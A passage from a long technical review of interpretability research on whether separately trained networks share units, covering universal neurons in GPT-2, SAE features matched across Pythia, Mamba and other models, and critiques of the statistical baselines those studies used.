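The best-matched layer in the 2015 study was conv1, whose units are also the easiest to predict in advance. Networks trained on natural photographs tend to develop first-layer filters for edges and patches of colour. When Li and colleagues clustered the matching conv1 units, they found these filters, including groups for diagonal edges at 45 and 135 degrees.

This explains the matches, but they are still real. When Khosla and Williams randomly rotated the 64 first-layer filters of an AlexNet, hardly any edge detectors remained. Individual units therefore detect edges in a way that random mixtures of them mostly don't, which plausibly explains why real conv1 units match better than mixtures. But two networks that both detect edges may have learned nothing else in common. Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity near the input to the shared images and to the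 small number of parameters in each early filter, which limits how much networks can differ.

Kapoor and colleagues also attribute most of the alignment to shared images and architecture. In their tests, nearly all the eventual alignment appeared within the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy levelled off, and early layers were already well aligned before training began. However, their score allows any rotation between the two networks, so it shows when the networks come to share a space but not when their individual filters line up. Wang and colleagues also found some similarity between untrained networks, which they explain by initial weights drawn from the same distribution.

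Edge filters also make moderate correlations hard to interpret, because they vary continuously in angle, width and position. If two networks independently spread the 96 filters of a layer across that range, most filters will have a fairly similar one in the other network, even though neither network has reproduced a particular filter of the other. Researchers could measure this effect by matching conv1 against artificial edge and colour filters with random angles and widths. Only matches in excess of that baseline would show that two networks learned the same particular filters rather than just the same general type.

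## Universal neurons in GPT-2

Li and colleagues published match rates for convolutional networks in 2015 without a baseline, and rotation tests on similar networks came years later. Gurnee and colleagues included a rotation baseline in their main result. They compared copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and counted a neuron as universal only if it matched neurons in the other copies much better than it matched random mixtures of those neurons. About 1% of neurons passed in two of the three models they studied, and about 4% in the third.

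The five copies of GPT2-medium and five copies of the smaller GPT2-small come from a Stanford University replication of GPT-2. Copies of the same size share an architecture and a training set, OpenWebText, and differ only in their random seeds.

The neurons are in GPT-2's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. These layers apply GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, to each neuron's value individually, so the argument for why convolutional networks learn similar axes also applies here.

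### From 100 million tokens to one number per neuron

Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile through each copy, in passages of up to 512 tokens. The Pile is a large collection of web pages, code, medical abstracts and other text. The researchers left out padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each passage.

GPT2-medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 neurons. For each neuron in the first copy, the researchers computed its correlation with every neuron in the second copy, in any layer, and kept the highest. They repeated this with the other three copies. Each pair of copies requires almost 10 billion correlations. Storing the activations would take about 39 terabytes per copy (the paper's figure is 36 petabytes for two, probably a unit error), so they kept running totals and calculated the correlations at the end.

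For the baseline, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a layer's 4,096 neurons with 4,096 random mixtures of them and repeated the search for best matches. A neuron's excess correlation is how much its best match among real neurons exceeds its best match in the baseline, averaged over the four comparison copies. They count a neuron as universal if this is above 0.5, though they say there is no principled threshold.

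### Results in three models

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 465 | 1.26% |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |

The counts for Pythia-160M and GPT2-small match the published percentages. For GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues report 1.23%, but 1,253 of 98,304 is 1.27%. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2024 still contains both figures. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but anyone citing the result should use the count.

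GPT2-small has more universal neurons than GPT2-medium, although it has little more than a third as many neurons overall. One explanation Gurnee and colleagues offer is that universal neurons become scarcer as models grow. Pythia-160M is evidence that size isn't the whole explanation, because it has the same number of layers and neurons per layer as GPT2-small but less than a third as many universal neurons. The two models differ in their training text, in how they encode a token's position, and in dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. GPT2-small also has more neurons with similar weights. Three models are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

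Gurnee and colleagues also plot the distributions of the raw best matches, the baseline and the excess. GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M have almost identical distributions, and GPT2-small is the outlier. The baseline is the best correlation among thousands of mixtures, so it is practically always positive. Subtracting it can therefore only lower the number of neurons above 0.5.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a later study, gives an idea of how much the correction matters. It measured the share of universal neurons in GPT2-small at several thresholds. In the latest checkpoint tested, 11.33% of neurons had an excess correlation above 0.4, 5.71% above 0.5 and 2.41% above 0.6. If every neuron had a baseline of 0.1, a raw threshold of 0.5 would equal an excess threshold of 0.4, so leaving out the correction would double the match rate from 5.71% to 11.33%. With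 a baseline of 0.2, the same raw threshold would equal an excess threshold of 0.3. Extrapolating the trend to 0.3 gives roughly 20% of neurons, more than three times the corrected share.

The result also fits with the much smaller effect of rotation that de Varda and colleagues found, a drop of 0.02 in the average over all units. If 1.27% of neurons have an excess correlation of 0.6 and the rest have none, the average excess is less than 0.01, so a few neurons can match very well while barely changing the average. De Varda and colleagues also compared 768 units per layer of Pythia-160M, which has 3,072 feed-forward neurons per layer, so they were probably measuring the vector that passes between layers, where no function acts on each unit separately.

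Two further results suggest that the matches are not flukes of particular pairs of models. The gap between a universal neuron's best and worst match among the four copies averages 0.105. For four normally distributed values, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a neuron that matches well in one copy usually matches well in the others. A neuron's best match also tends to be at a similar depth, whereas a match in a random layer would be in the same layer only 1 time in 24. But random mixtures of a layer's neurons might also match best at their own depth, so this is stronger evidence that layers correspond than that individual neurons do.

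### Sparse neurons against bell-shaped mixtures

The baseline is weaker for neurons that are mostly inactive with occasional large spikes, as universal neurons are. It uses weighted sums of thousands of neurons, which tend towards a normal distribution. A normally distributed variable cannot correlate highly with a neuron that is nearly always off, even if the two are as closely related as possible.

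The limit is easy to calculate for a neuron that fires with constant strength on a share p of all tokens. Its highest possible correlation with a normal variable is

φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The correlation only reaches this limit if the mixture takes its largest values on exactly the tokens where the neuron fires.

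| Share of tokens on which the neuron fires | Highest possible baseline | Raw correlation needed if the baseline is at its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | cannot pass |
| 10% | 0.58 | cannot pass |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.61 |

These values are approximate for real neurons, which fire with varying strength. A few very strong neurons can also dominate a mixture and keep it from becoming bell-shaped.

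Sparse neurons can pass without having a true counterpart. Suppose a neuron in one copy of the model fires on all French text, which makes up 0.1% of the tokens, and the closest neuron in another copy fires on French and on an equal amount of Spanish. The two correlate at about 0.71. The baseline is at most 0.11, so the excess is at least 0.60 and the neuron passes, even though half of its partner's activity is on Spanish.

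Dense neurons have the opposite problem, because the excess can be at most 1 minus the baseline. A neuron with a baseline of 0.5 or more therefore cannot count as universal, even if every other copy contains an exact duplicate of it. Dividing the excess by 1 minus the baseline would remove this ceiling, so an exact duplicate would always score 1, as it does in the calibrated score of Gröger and colleagues.

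This bias affects one of the study's main findings. Universal neurons have spiky activations, while those of other neurons are close to normally distributed. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that each universal neuron responds to a single thing. Some of the contrast may come from the criterion, because skewed neurons pass it more easily. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, which the criterion does not obviously favour. Training penalised large weights in these models, so those that remained were presumably useful.

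A fairer baseline would replace the mixtures with random neurons that fire as rarely as the real ones. To build each one, one could project the layer's input onto a random direction, add a constant so that the result exceeds zero as often as the neuron it stands in for, and apply GELU. If these random neurons matched the French neuron at 0.6, a real match of 0.71 would no longer look impressive.

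### Estimating the false-match rate at 0.5

Gurnee and colleagues do not report how many neurons would pass the threshold if individual neurons were no more special than random mixtures of neurons. To measure this, one could mix each layer twice, with two independent random matrices, and treat the first set of mixtures as the real neurons. Each neuron's excess correlation would then be its highest correlation with the first set minus its highest with the second, averaged over the four copies. The share of neurons above 0.5 would be the false-match rate.

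That rate is probably close to zero. If a layer's activations vary equally in 100 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 mixtures has a standard deviation of about 0.03 across random matrices. The difference between two such matches, averaged over four copies, has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a threshold of 0.5 is more than 20 standard deviations from zero.

The threshold is therefore much stricter than it needs to be to rule out luck in drawing the mixtures. The 1.27% covers only neurons that match strongly, so it is lower than the share that match better than mixtures, which may include many neurons with an excess of only 0.2. However, comparing two rotated layers would not reveal the problem with sparse neurons, because both sets of mixtures have bell-shaped distributions. Estimating how many universal neurons are loose matches like the French one requires the artificial sparse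 neurons.

### Near-duplicates and single-token neurons

Several neurons in one copy can have the same best match in another, so six neurons for the same word can all count as universal even if the other copy has only one. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many seemingly duplicate universal neurons they found. Their most striking example is a group of 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a passage. If all 105 are among the 1,253 universal neurons in GPT2-medium, they make up 8% of them. It is unclear how they qualified as universal, since the correlations exclude that marker, but they presumably match through weaker activity on other tokens.

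Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons' weights and found very few exact duplicates. They suggest that some of these neurons respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, or that the model averages several imperfect detectors to reduce error. Either way, the 1,253 neurons have fewer than 1,253 distinct functions. Grouping the universal neurons in one copy of the model by their correlations with each other and counting the groups would give a better estimate of the number of functions.

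Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests to find out what universal neurons respond to. Each test splits tokens by a property, such as whether they contain a digit, and measures how much the split reduces the variance in a neuron's activation. The most common type they found responds to a single word or part of a word and occurs mainly in the first two layers. Others respond to a particular letter (18 of the 26 letters have at least one such neuron), the previous token, a position in the passage, a grammatical form or a topic.

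The single-token neurons are the easiest to explain without any deep similarity between models. Both copies receive the same text, and a token's identity is still easy to recover in the first layers. If each copy uses one neuron to detect "an", the two neurons will correlate almost perfectly because "an" occurs at the same positions for both. The match is real, and a shuffle or rotation should not remove it, but it shows little more than that both models use neurons to detect common tokens.

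Many early-layer neurons in Meta's OPT models also detect single tokens or short sequences of tokens, according to *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis), which studied models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

The word detectors in GPT-2 do somewhat more than look up tokens. The tokens for "an" also appear inside longer words such as "anagram" and "gigantism", and near-duplicate neurons can respond differently depending on whether "an" is a separate word, the start of a word or a later part of one. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model uses these neurons to extend what it stores about each token.

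The paper does not count how many of the 1,253 universal neurons are single-token detectors. One could estimate the number by adding an artificial unit for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, active only on that token, and matching every neuron against these units too. If a universal neuron matches an artificial unit as well as it matches its partner in another copy, the match between copies is evidence of little more than shared text. Models with random weights are another control.

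### Shared patterns that need no matching

Some evidence that GPT-2 copies develop similar neurons doesn't depend on searching for matching neurons, so it needs no correction for chance matches. Gurnee and colleagues examined each neuron's output weights to see which tokens it makes more or less likely as the next word. Some neurons raise the probability of a narrow set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, while others lower the probability of such a set. In all five copies of GPT2-medium, neurons that raise probabilities become increasingly common after about the middle of the network, but those that lower them outnumber them in the last layers. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, show largely the same pattern.

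Almost all universal neurons in the later layers of GPT2-medium affect the next token in this way, so they do more than detect the current token. But the pattern only describes how many neurons of each kind a layer contains, and two copies of the model could have the same proportions without sharing any neurons.

### Universal neurons during training

Nandan and colleagues measured excess correlation in the five copies of GPT2-small over 5 million tokens at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training (100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps).

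| Training steps | Share with excess above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

These shares are not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%. Nandan and colleagues apply the threshold to each pair of copies and average the resulting shares, while Gurnee and colleagues average the excess over four pairs before applying the threshold. More neurons lie just below 0.5 than just above it, so variation between pairs moves more neurons above the threshold than below it. If GPT2-small varies between seeds as little as GPT2-medium does, applying the threshold to each pair would raise the share by only about a tenth, but 5.71% is 37% higher than 4.16%. The rest of the difference may come from the smaller sample of text, the earlier checkpoint or the treatment of the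 start-of-passage marker.

At the 0.5 threshold, the first checkpoint already has 83% of the share of universal neurons found at the last one. Most of the emergence must therefore have happened in the first quarter of training, which Nandan and colleagues did not measure. They conclude that universal neurons emerge early and then increase steadily, but the share rose by 0.82 percentage points in the first interval and only 0.15 in the second.

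The paper also reports that more than 80% of universal neurons are still universal at the next checkpoint. The rate is above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the early middle layers. Only about 6% would persist if each checkpoint's universal neurons were a fresh random selection, so the label is clearly stable. But checkpoints contain the same neurons at different points in training. If a neuron's weights changed little between 100,000 and 200,000 steps, its matches would also change little, and the high rate would show that training had slowed down. Correlating each neuron with its own earlier version would show how much universal and other neurons change between checkpoints.

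Nandan and colleagues then tested how much universal neurons affect the model's predictions. They set the neurons' outputs to zero and used KL divergence to measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities. The predictions changed substantially, but they changed very little when non-universal neurons were removed instead. The effect was largest in the first layer.

The description of the control is hard to believe. Nandan and colleagues write that they removed all non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the model's feed-forward neurons. If the model barely changed after losing that many, that would be a much bigger discovery than universal neurons. They may have used a smaller control group, perhaps the same size as the universal group, but they do not give a number.

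Even with groups of equal size, the comparison would favour the universal neurons, because their weights are larger and removing a neuron with large weights changes more of the model's output. Removing the neurons that respond to the start-of-passage marker could have an especially large effect. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the neurons with the largest weights are of this kind. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, often focus on the start marker when their output isn't needed, so removing these neurons could affect every later prediction. A convincing control would match each universal neuron with a non-universal one from the same layer, with similar weights and a similar firing rate. It would also repeat the test without the start-marker neurons.

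### Larger and newer models

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether universal neurons become rarer in larger models, because few large models have been trained with several random seeds. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* avoids this problem by comparing models of similar size from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5). The models range from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and the comparison uses about 10 million tokens from the Pile. Because the families tokenize text differently, the study averages each neuron's activation over spans of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models.

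The number of mutual nearest neighbours grows roughly as N^0.5 to N^0.7, where N is the number of neurons and the exponent depends on the families compared. Over the study's range of about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the count therefore increases by a factor of 7 to 15, while the share of neurons in such pairs falls by a factor of 3 to 7.

The share also falls between GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, but the two studies disagree about the count. GPT2-medium has 2.7 times as many neurons, so a power law with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 predicts 1.6 to 2 times as many universal neurons, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found 18% fewer. From Pythia-160M to GPT2-medium, the count rises by a factor of 2.7 and the share does not fall. Comparisons between two models this close in size are weak evidence about scaling, particularly when one of them is GPT2-small.

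The decline in the share has a plausible explanation. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is unlikely to recur, because another network would have to combine the same things by accident. Neurons that respond to a single important feature are more likely to recur. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* turns this into a simple model. A feature's importance falls with its rank r as r^(−β), where β is greater than 1, and the network's capacity for separating features is proportional to N. The network gains most by using that capacity on the most important features. The number of features with a dedicated neuron then grows as N^(1/β).

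The observed powers would correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The study does not measure β separately, and assuming that β is greater than 1 already implies growth slower than N. The model also predicts that shared neurons become more selective as networks grow, and the measurements agree. In larger Pythia models, the output weights of shared neurons concentrate on fewer tokens, while those of the other neurons remain unselective.

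In one test, a single shared neuron from Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several programming languages. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no mutual match scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. The difference is large, but it comes from one chosen pair of neurons.

In the study's first null, networks with random weights produce few mutual pairs, and their number does not grow systematically with size. In the second, the growth disappears when the inputs of the two models no longer correspond. These controls show that the trend requires training and shared text, but not whether it requires individual neurons to recur. Random mixtures of a trained layer's neurons might also form mutual pairs, and any mutual pair counts however low its correlation. Repeating the search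 with one model's layers rotated would show how many pairs depend on individual neurons, and whether that number still grows with size.

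## Sparse-autoencoder features matched between separately trained language models

Only 1% to 4% of GPT-2's neurons recurred strongly enough to count as universal. If models store features as directions that span many neurons, neurons are the wrong units to match, and SAE features should recur more often than neurons do. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this on two small language models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

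The models, A and B, each have one layer with 512 neurons. Both were trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile and differ only in their random seed. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on each model's neuron activations, using about 8 billion activation vectors and different tokens for the two models. Of the features from A, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups, leaving 3,636 features.

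For each feature in A, the researchers searched for the feature in B with the highest activation correlation over 40,960,000 tokens. The median of these highest correlations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the same search among the models' neurons.

### The neuron figure as a comparison

The 0.46 measures how well neurons, another kind of trained unit, match between A and B. Some neurons may really recur in both, so 0.46 isn't a chance baseline, and subtracting it from 0.72 wouldn't give the part due to real matches.

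A feature also has about seven times as many possible partners as a neuron. For unrelated candidates and independent inputs, that raises the chance ceiling by only 15%, but the effect is larger if the models share a space. Suppose the neuron activations varied equally in about 40 dimensions. Even if the models shared no neurons, the best of 512 random mixtures would have a median correlation of 0.46, and the best of 3,636 would have a median of 0.53. The extra candidates would then explain 0.07 of the 0.26 gap between features and neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained dictionaries with 512 features, and matching those would remove the difference in the number of candidates.

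Sparsity is harder to equalise between neurons and features. One neuron in the study responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and such mixtures rarely recur in another model. A feature that fires on a single common word has a match if any feature in the other model detects that word. The gap in match rates between features and neurons supports the claim that features are better units, but it partly reflects how easy some features are to match.

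### How much of the 0.72 is chance

Bricken and colleagues report no null for the match, but we can estimate the input-permutation null from the token count. With 4,096 candidates and 40,960,000 independent tokens, the ceiling for the best chance correlation is about 0.0006. If only 100,000 inputs are independent, the ceiling rises to 0.013.

Rare firing raises these values somewhat. The rarest features the study kept fire on about 41 tokens in the correlation set. Two such features that share one token and fire with constant strength correlate at 0.024. Uneven strengths could push the correlation much higher for a few pairs, but not for half of all features, so the median would stay near 0.72 after this correction.

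The rotated-basis null needs more care with SAE features than with neurons. Rotating model B's neurons before training its SAE would achieve little, because an SAE can use any direction and should find much the same features. Mixing the finished features would produce a bell-shaped baseline that almost any sparse feature beats, as with GPT-2's sparse neurons. The fairer null is again a set of random directions, here in model B's activations, that fire as rarely as the real features.

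Using an untrained model as the null would test how much of the match comes from the text alone. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of model A with shuffled weights and found that many of its features responded to single tokens, but they used this SAE to judge interpretability, not to match features.

A rough check is possible for four features that the paper examines closely. It reports how well each feature correlates with an automatic test for the feature's apparent subject, such as whether a token belongs to Arabic script. If the matching feature in B tracks the subject equally well and the two features share nothing else, the correlation between them should be the square of the feature's correlation with the test.

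| Subject of the feature | Correlation with the automatic test | Best match in B | Expected from the subject alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Base64 (data encoded as text) | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

All four pairs agree more closely than a shared subject would explain. The extra agreement could still come from the text, because the automatic tests are crude. For example, the base64 feature fires mostly on letters, while another feature fires on single digits, and two models could both learn this narrower pattern from the same data. Bricken and colleagues also chose these features because they were easy to analyse, so the table is weak evidence about the typical match.

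### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can fire on the same tokens and still affect their models differently. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the next token is nearly linear, so multiplying its decoder direction by the model's output weights shows how much the feature raises or lowers each token's score. The resulting numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, are called logit weights.

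The Arabic features have an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. In another pair, both features fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predict the full stop that follows. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively.

Bricken and colleagues attribute the disagreement to interference. Under superposition, a feature that raises the tokens it should predict also slightly shifts many irrelevant ones. These small shifts differ between models and are so numerous that they dominate the correlation. In the Arabic pair, the tokens for Arabic characters have high weights in both models, while the rest have seemingly random weights.

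A simple calculation shows that this explanation can account for such a low figure. Suppose two features give the same high weight to 1% of the vocabulary and independent random weights to everything else. If the high weight is 5.5 times the standard deviation of the random ones, the overall correlation is only 0.23, even though the features match exactly on the high-weight tokens. For the "pone" features, only the full stop has a high weight in both models. One token among tens of thousands barely affects the correlation, so its sign depends on the noise.

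Removing each feature and recording the change in the model's predictions would be a more direct test, but Bricken and colleagues considered it too expensive. They used an approximation instead:

attribution at a token = the feature's activation there × its logit weight for the token that actually comes next.

Attribution similarity is the correlation between two features' attributions, which ignore tokens that never follow the feature. It agrees much better with activation correlation than logit-weight correlation does. Bricken and colleagues conclude that in their one-layer models, activation correlation is also a good proxy for similarity of effect.

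Some of that agreement follows from the definition of attribution, which includes activation as a factor. The "pone" feature is almost always followed by a full stop, so its attribution is nearly its activation times a constant. Any two features with activations correlated at 0.98 and positive weights for the full stop would have an attribution similarity of about 0.98, even if one had a hundred times the other's effect. A random-pairing null, which keeps the matched activations but gives one feature the logit weights of a randomly chosen feature, would show how much this matters. If attribution similarity stayed high, it would add little information beyond activation correlation.

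### Features in a Transformer and a Mamba model

The two models in that study share an architecture. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared models with different architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer and relies on attention, whereas Mamba-130M carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. Both were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer.

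Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's neurons, so Wang and colleagues matched SAE features. They trained a separate SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, on the vector that passes between layers. They then ran 1 million tokens of web text and other material through both models. For each of the 294,912 Pythia features, they took the highest correlation with any of the 589,824 Mamba features across all layers.

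The average best match was 0.681. More than 55% of the Pythia features had a match above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95. The study compares the average with several reference levels that correct for different things.

| Comparison | Average best match | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia features with Mamba features | 0.681 | The main result |
| Pythia features with another Pythia seed | 0.725 | Variation from retraining the model and its SAEs |
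| Pythia features with a second set of SAEs on the same model | 0.806 | Variation from retraining the SAEs alone |
| Pythia features with random SAEs | below about 0.196 | The search, sparse firing and what random directions pick up |
| Pythia neurons with Mamba activations | 0.291 | Matching without SAEs |
| Random baseline for neurons | 0.078 | Chance level for the neuron comparison |

The upper references show how much similarity to expect when the architecture stays the same. Retraining the SAEs lowers the average correlation from 1 to 0.806, retraining the model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.044. The 0.806 isn't comparable with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose report, which is a match rate.

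The neuron reference is less useful. It compares Pythia's neurons with the outputs of a similar function inside Mamba's blocks, but those outputs play a different role, and Wang and colleagues doubt that the comparison makes sense. Its low average is unsurprising, and the difference between 0.681 and 0.291 mainly shows that SAEs make the two designs comparable.

### What the random SAE corrects for

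The random SAEs have as many features as the Mamba SAEs and the same sparsity, because Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest activations on each token. They drew the baseline 16 times and fitted a normal distribution to the averages. A random average would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time, so the typical random average is a little lower.

For 589,824 unrelated candidates and 1 million independent tokens, the chance ceiling is 0.005. The random-SAE baseline is almost forty times higher, which would make sense if the random SAEs were applied to Mamba's real activations. Random directions would then still respond to the text, and some would respond to roughly the same tokens as a Pythia feature. If so, the baseline is close to the sparse null that the one-layer study lacked, and it corrects for the search over many candidates, for sparse firing and for text statistics that any direction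 can pick up. However, the random SAEs match the average sparsity of learned features but not necessarily their uneven firing rates.

Subtracting the baseline of 0.196 leaves an excess similarity of 0.485 for Mamba. If the same baseline applies to the other Pythia seed, its excess is 0.529, so Mamba's excess is about 92% as large.

The published figures also limit how many matches the random baseline could explain. If random best matches average at most 0.196 and are never negative, no more than 28% of them can exceed 0.7, because a larger share would push the average above 0.196. In the observed data, 55% of Pythia features have a match above 0.7, so the random SAEs can't account for the matches of at least 27% of Pythia features. The random SAEs could produce matches above 0.95 for at most 21% of features, while more than 25% of Pythia features have one. These limits are worst cases, and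 the random rates are probably far lower. Publishing the share of random matches above each threshold would show the actual rates.

Features that fire on very few tokens can also match by coincidence. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about ten times in the sample, and two features that each fire only once, on the same token, correlate at 1. Neel Nanda, who replicated the one-layer study in a comment published with it, found one input on which 95% of his very rare features fired together. Requiring a minimum number of firings would exclude such coincidences, as would choosing the matches on half the tokens and scoring them on the other half.

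### How stable the Mamba result is

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other SAEs, texts and model sizes.

| Setting | Mamba | Other Pythia model | Second set of SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Weaker sparsity penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| Stronger sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| Twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
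| SAEs with a fixed number of active features | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The average for Mamba ranges from 0.64 to 0.79, but it is always 0.02 to 0.06 below the average for the other Pythia model. The drop from changing the architecture is therefore small and varies less than the average itself. The study gives a numerical random baseline only for the main experiment, so it is unclear whether larger models have higher averages because their features match better or because their chance level is higher.

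The direction of the search matters more than that gap. Starting from Mamba's features instead of Pythia's raises the average from 0.68 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which match more easily. They also tested RWKV, a design that combines ideas from transformers and older recurrent networks. The average is 0.55 from RWKV to Mamba and 0.71 from Mamba to RWKV. Because the two directions can differ by 0.16, a single direction is a poor measure of how much difference the architecture makes.

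The averages also count some features more than once, because the vector passed between layers carries much of its content forward and the same feature can appear in the SAEs of many layers. Counting each such feature once would show whether the repeats inflate the averages. Deeper layers match less well than early ones.

### The features without a match

Most features with a match close to 1 are simple and fire on one word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Like the matches among GPT-2's single-token neurons, these matches are weak evidence of deeper similarity between the models.

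At correlations between about 0.3 and 0.8, Wang and colleagues found more complex features that share a theme but differ in how strongly they respond to particular examples. One Pythia feature responds to kinds of intellectual works, while its best match, with a correlation below 0.4, responds to long words related to books, videos and events. A low correlation can therefore occur when two features share a subject or when their subjects only overlap, and correlation alone can't distinguish the two cases.

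Most of the features that Wang and colleagues inspected below 0.2 had no discernible pattern. They suggest that these features come from noise in training the SAEs or the models. The random SAE's average is close to 0.2, so these features match about as well as the typical feature matches random directions. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, because they could not tell a missing feature from a complex one that correlates weakly.

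They checked this account by having OpenAI's GPT-4o rate features for complexity and consistency. Simpler features matched better across seeds and architectures. But GPT-4o's ratings agree only loosely with human ratings, explaining 29% of their variance for complexity (64 features) and 17% for consistency (32 features).

Wang and colleagues cancel the effect of complexity by subtracting each feature's best-match score in the other Pythia seed from its best-match score in Mamba. The difference is within 0.05 of zero for more than 60% of features, which they describe as consistently present in both architectures. But a feature that scores only 0.15 in both models also has a difference of zero. The subtraction shows that changing the architecture has little effect on most features' scores, but only features with high scores in both models can count as shared.

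### Four newer models with different training data

Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, which may be why their features match almost as well as those of two seeds. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared four models trained on different text. The models have 1 to 2 billion parameters and come from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, each with its own tokenizer. To align the activations, they split the text into spans shared by all four tokenizers and recorded each model's activations at the last token of each span.

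Ognev and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 32,768 features on one late layer of each model and matched the features by highest correlation. The median correlation was 0.44. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds reached 0.770, so the figure between models is 57% of the figure within one model, compared with 84% for Pythia and Mamba. Different training data is a plausible reason for the lower percentage, but Ognev and colleagues also searched one layer per model rather than all of them, and they report medians rather than averages.

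A permutation null that preserves how often features fire gave a correlation of about 0. Permuting partners without repeating the search for the best match would give that result for almost any data, but the formula for the full search also gives a low chance ceiling, 0.008 with 32,768 candidates and 300,000 positions. Matching the models' raw activation coordinates instead of SAE features gave 0.14. These coordinates probably have little special meaning in this part of a transformer, so the comparison resembles a rotated-basis null, but with fewer candidates and no sparsity. The SAE features clearly exceed both levels. The study doesn't include a random SAE like the one used for Mamba, which would be a stricter test.

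Ognev and colleagues also compared the 50 positions that activate each feature most. Matched features from separate SAEs shared a median of 15 of these 50. They report a chance overlap of 0, which is right for a pair fixed in advance. With 100,000 positions, the best of 32,768 unrelated candidates would share about two, still far below 15.

The paper mainly proposes a single dictionary trained on all four models at once, whose features reach a median correlation of 0.785 between models. Training rewards this agreement, so the correlation is not evidence that separate models develop the same features. In an earlier configuration, the correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698 without the part of the training objective that makes each model's features reconstruct the other models' activations.

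Even these jointly trained features have only partly similar effects. Scores for how strongly each feature influences its model's output correlate at 0.48 on average between models. In a one-layer model, activation correlation may be a fair proxy for similar effects, but in deeper models later layers can use the same feature differently, so the effects need a separate test.

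## Features shared by sparse autoencoders trained on the same model

When an SAE feature from one model has no counterpart in another, the second model may lack the feature or its SAE may have missed it. Training two SAEs on the same model rules out the first possibility, because both SAEs take the same activations as input. In both the comparison of Pythia with Mamba and the comparison of four newer models, retraining the SAE alone lowered the typical best correlation from 1 to about 0.8.

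If a feature doesn't recur in another SAE trained on the same model, there is little reason to expect it in an SAE trained on a different model. If two SAEs trained on one model shared only 30% of their features, a cross-model match rate of 25%, which looks low by itself, would be most of the attainable overlap.

### The 30% in Llama 3 8B

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest feature activations on each token and set the rest to zero. They trained both SAEs in a pair on the same activations in the same order, so the two differed only in their random starting weights.

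Besides its decoder direction, each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly the feature responds to a given activation vector. Paulo and Belrose ran the one-to-one matching twice, once to maximise the total decoder cosine and once to maximise the total encoder cosine. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

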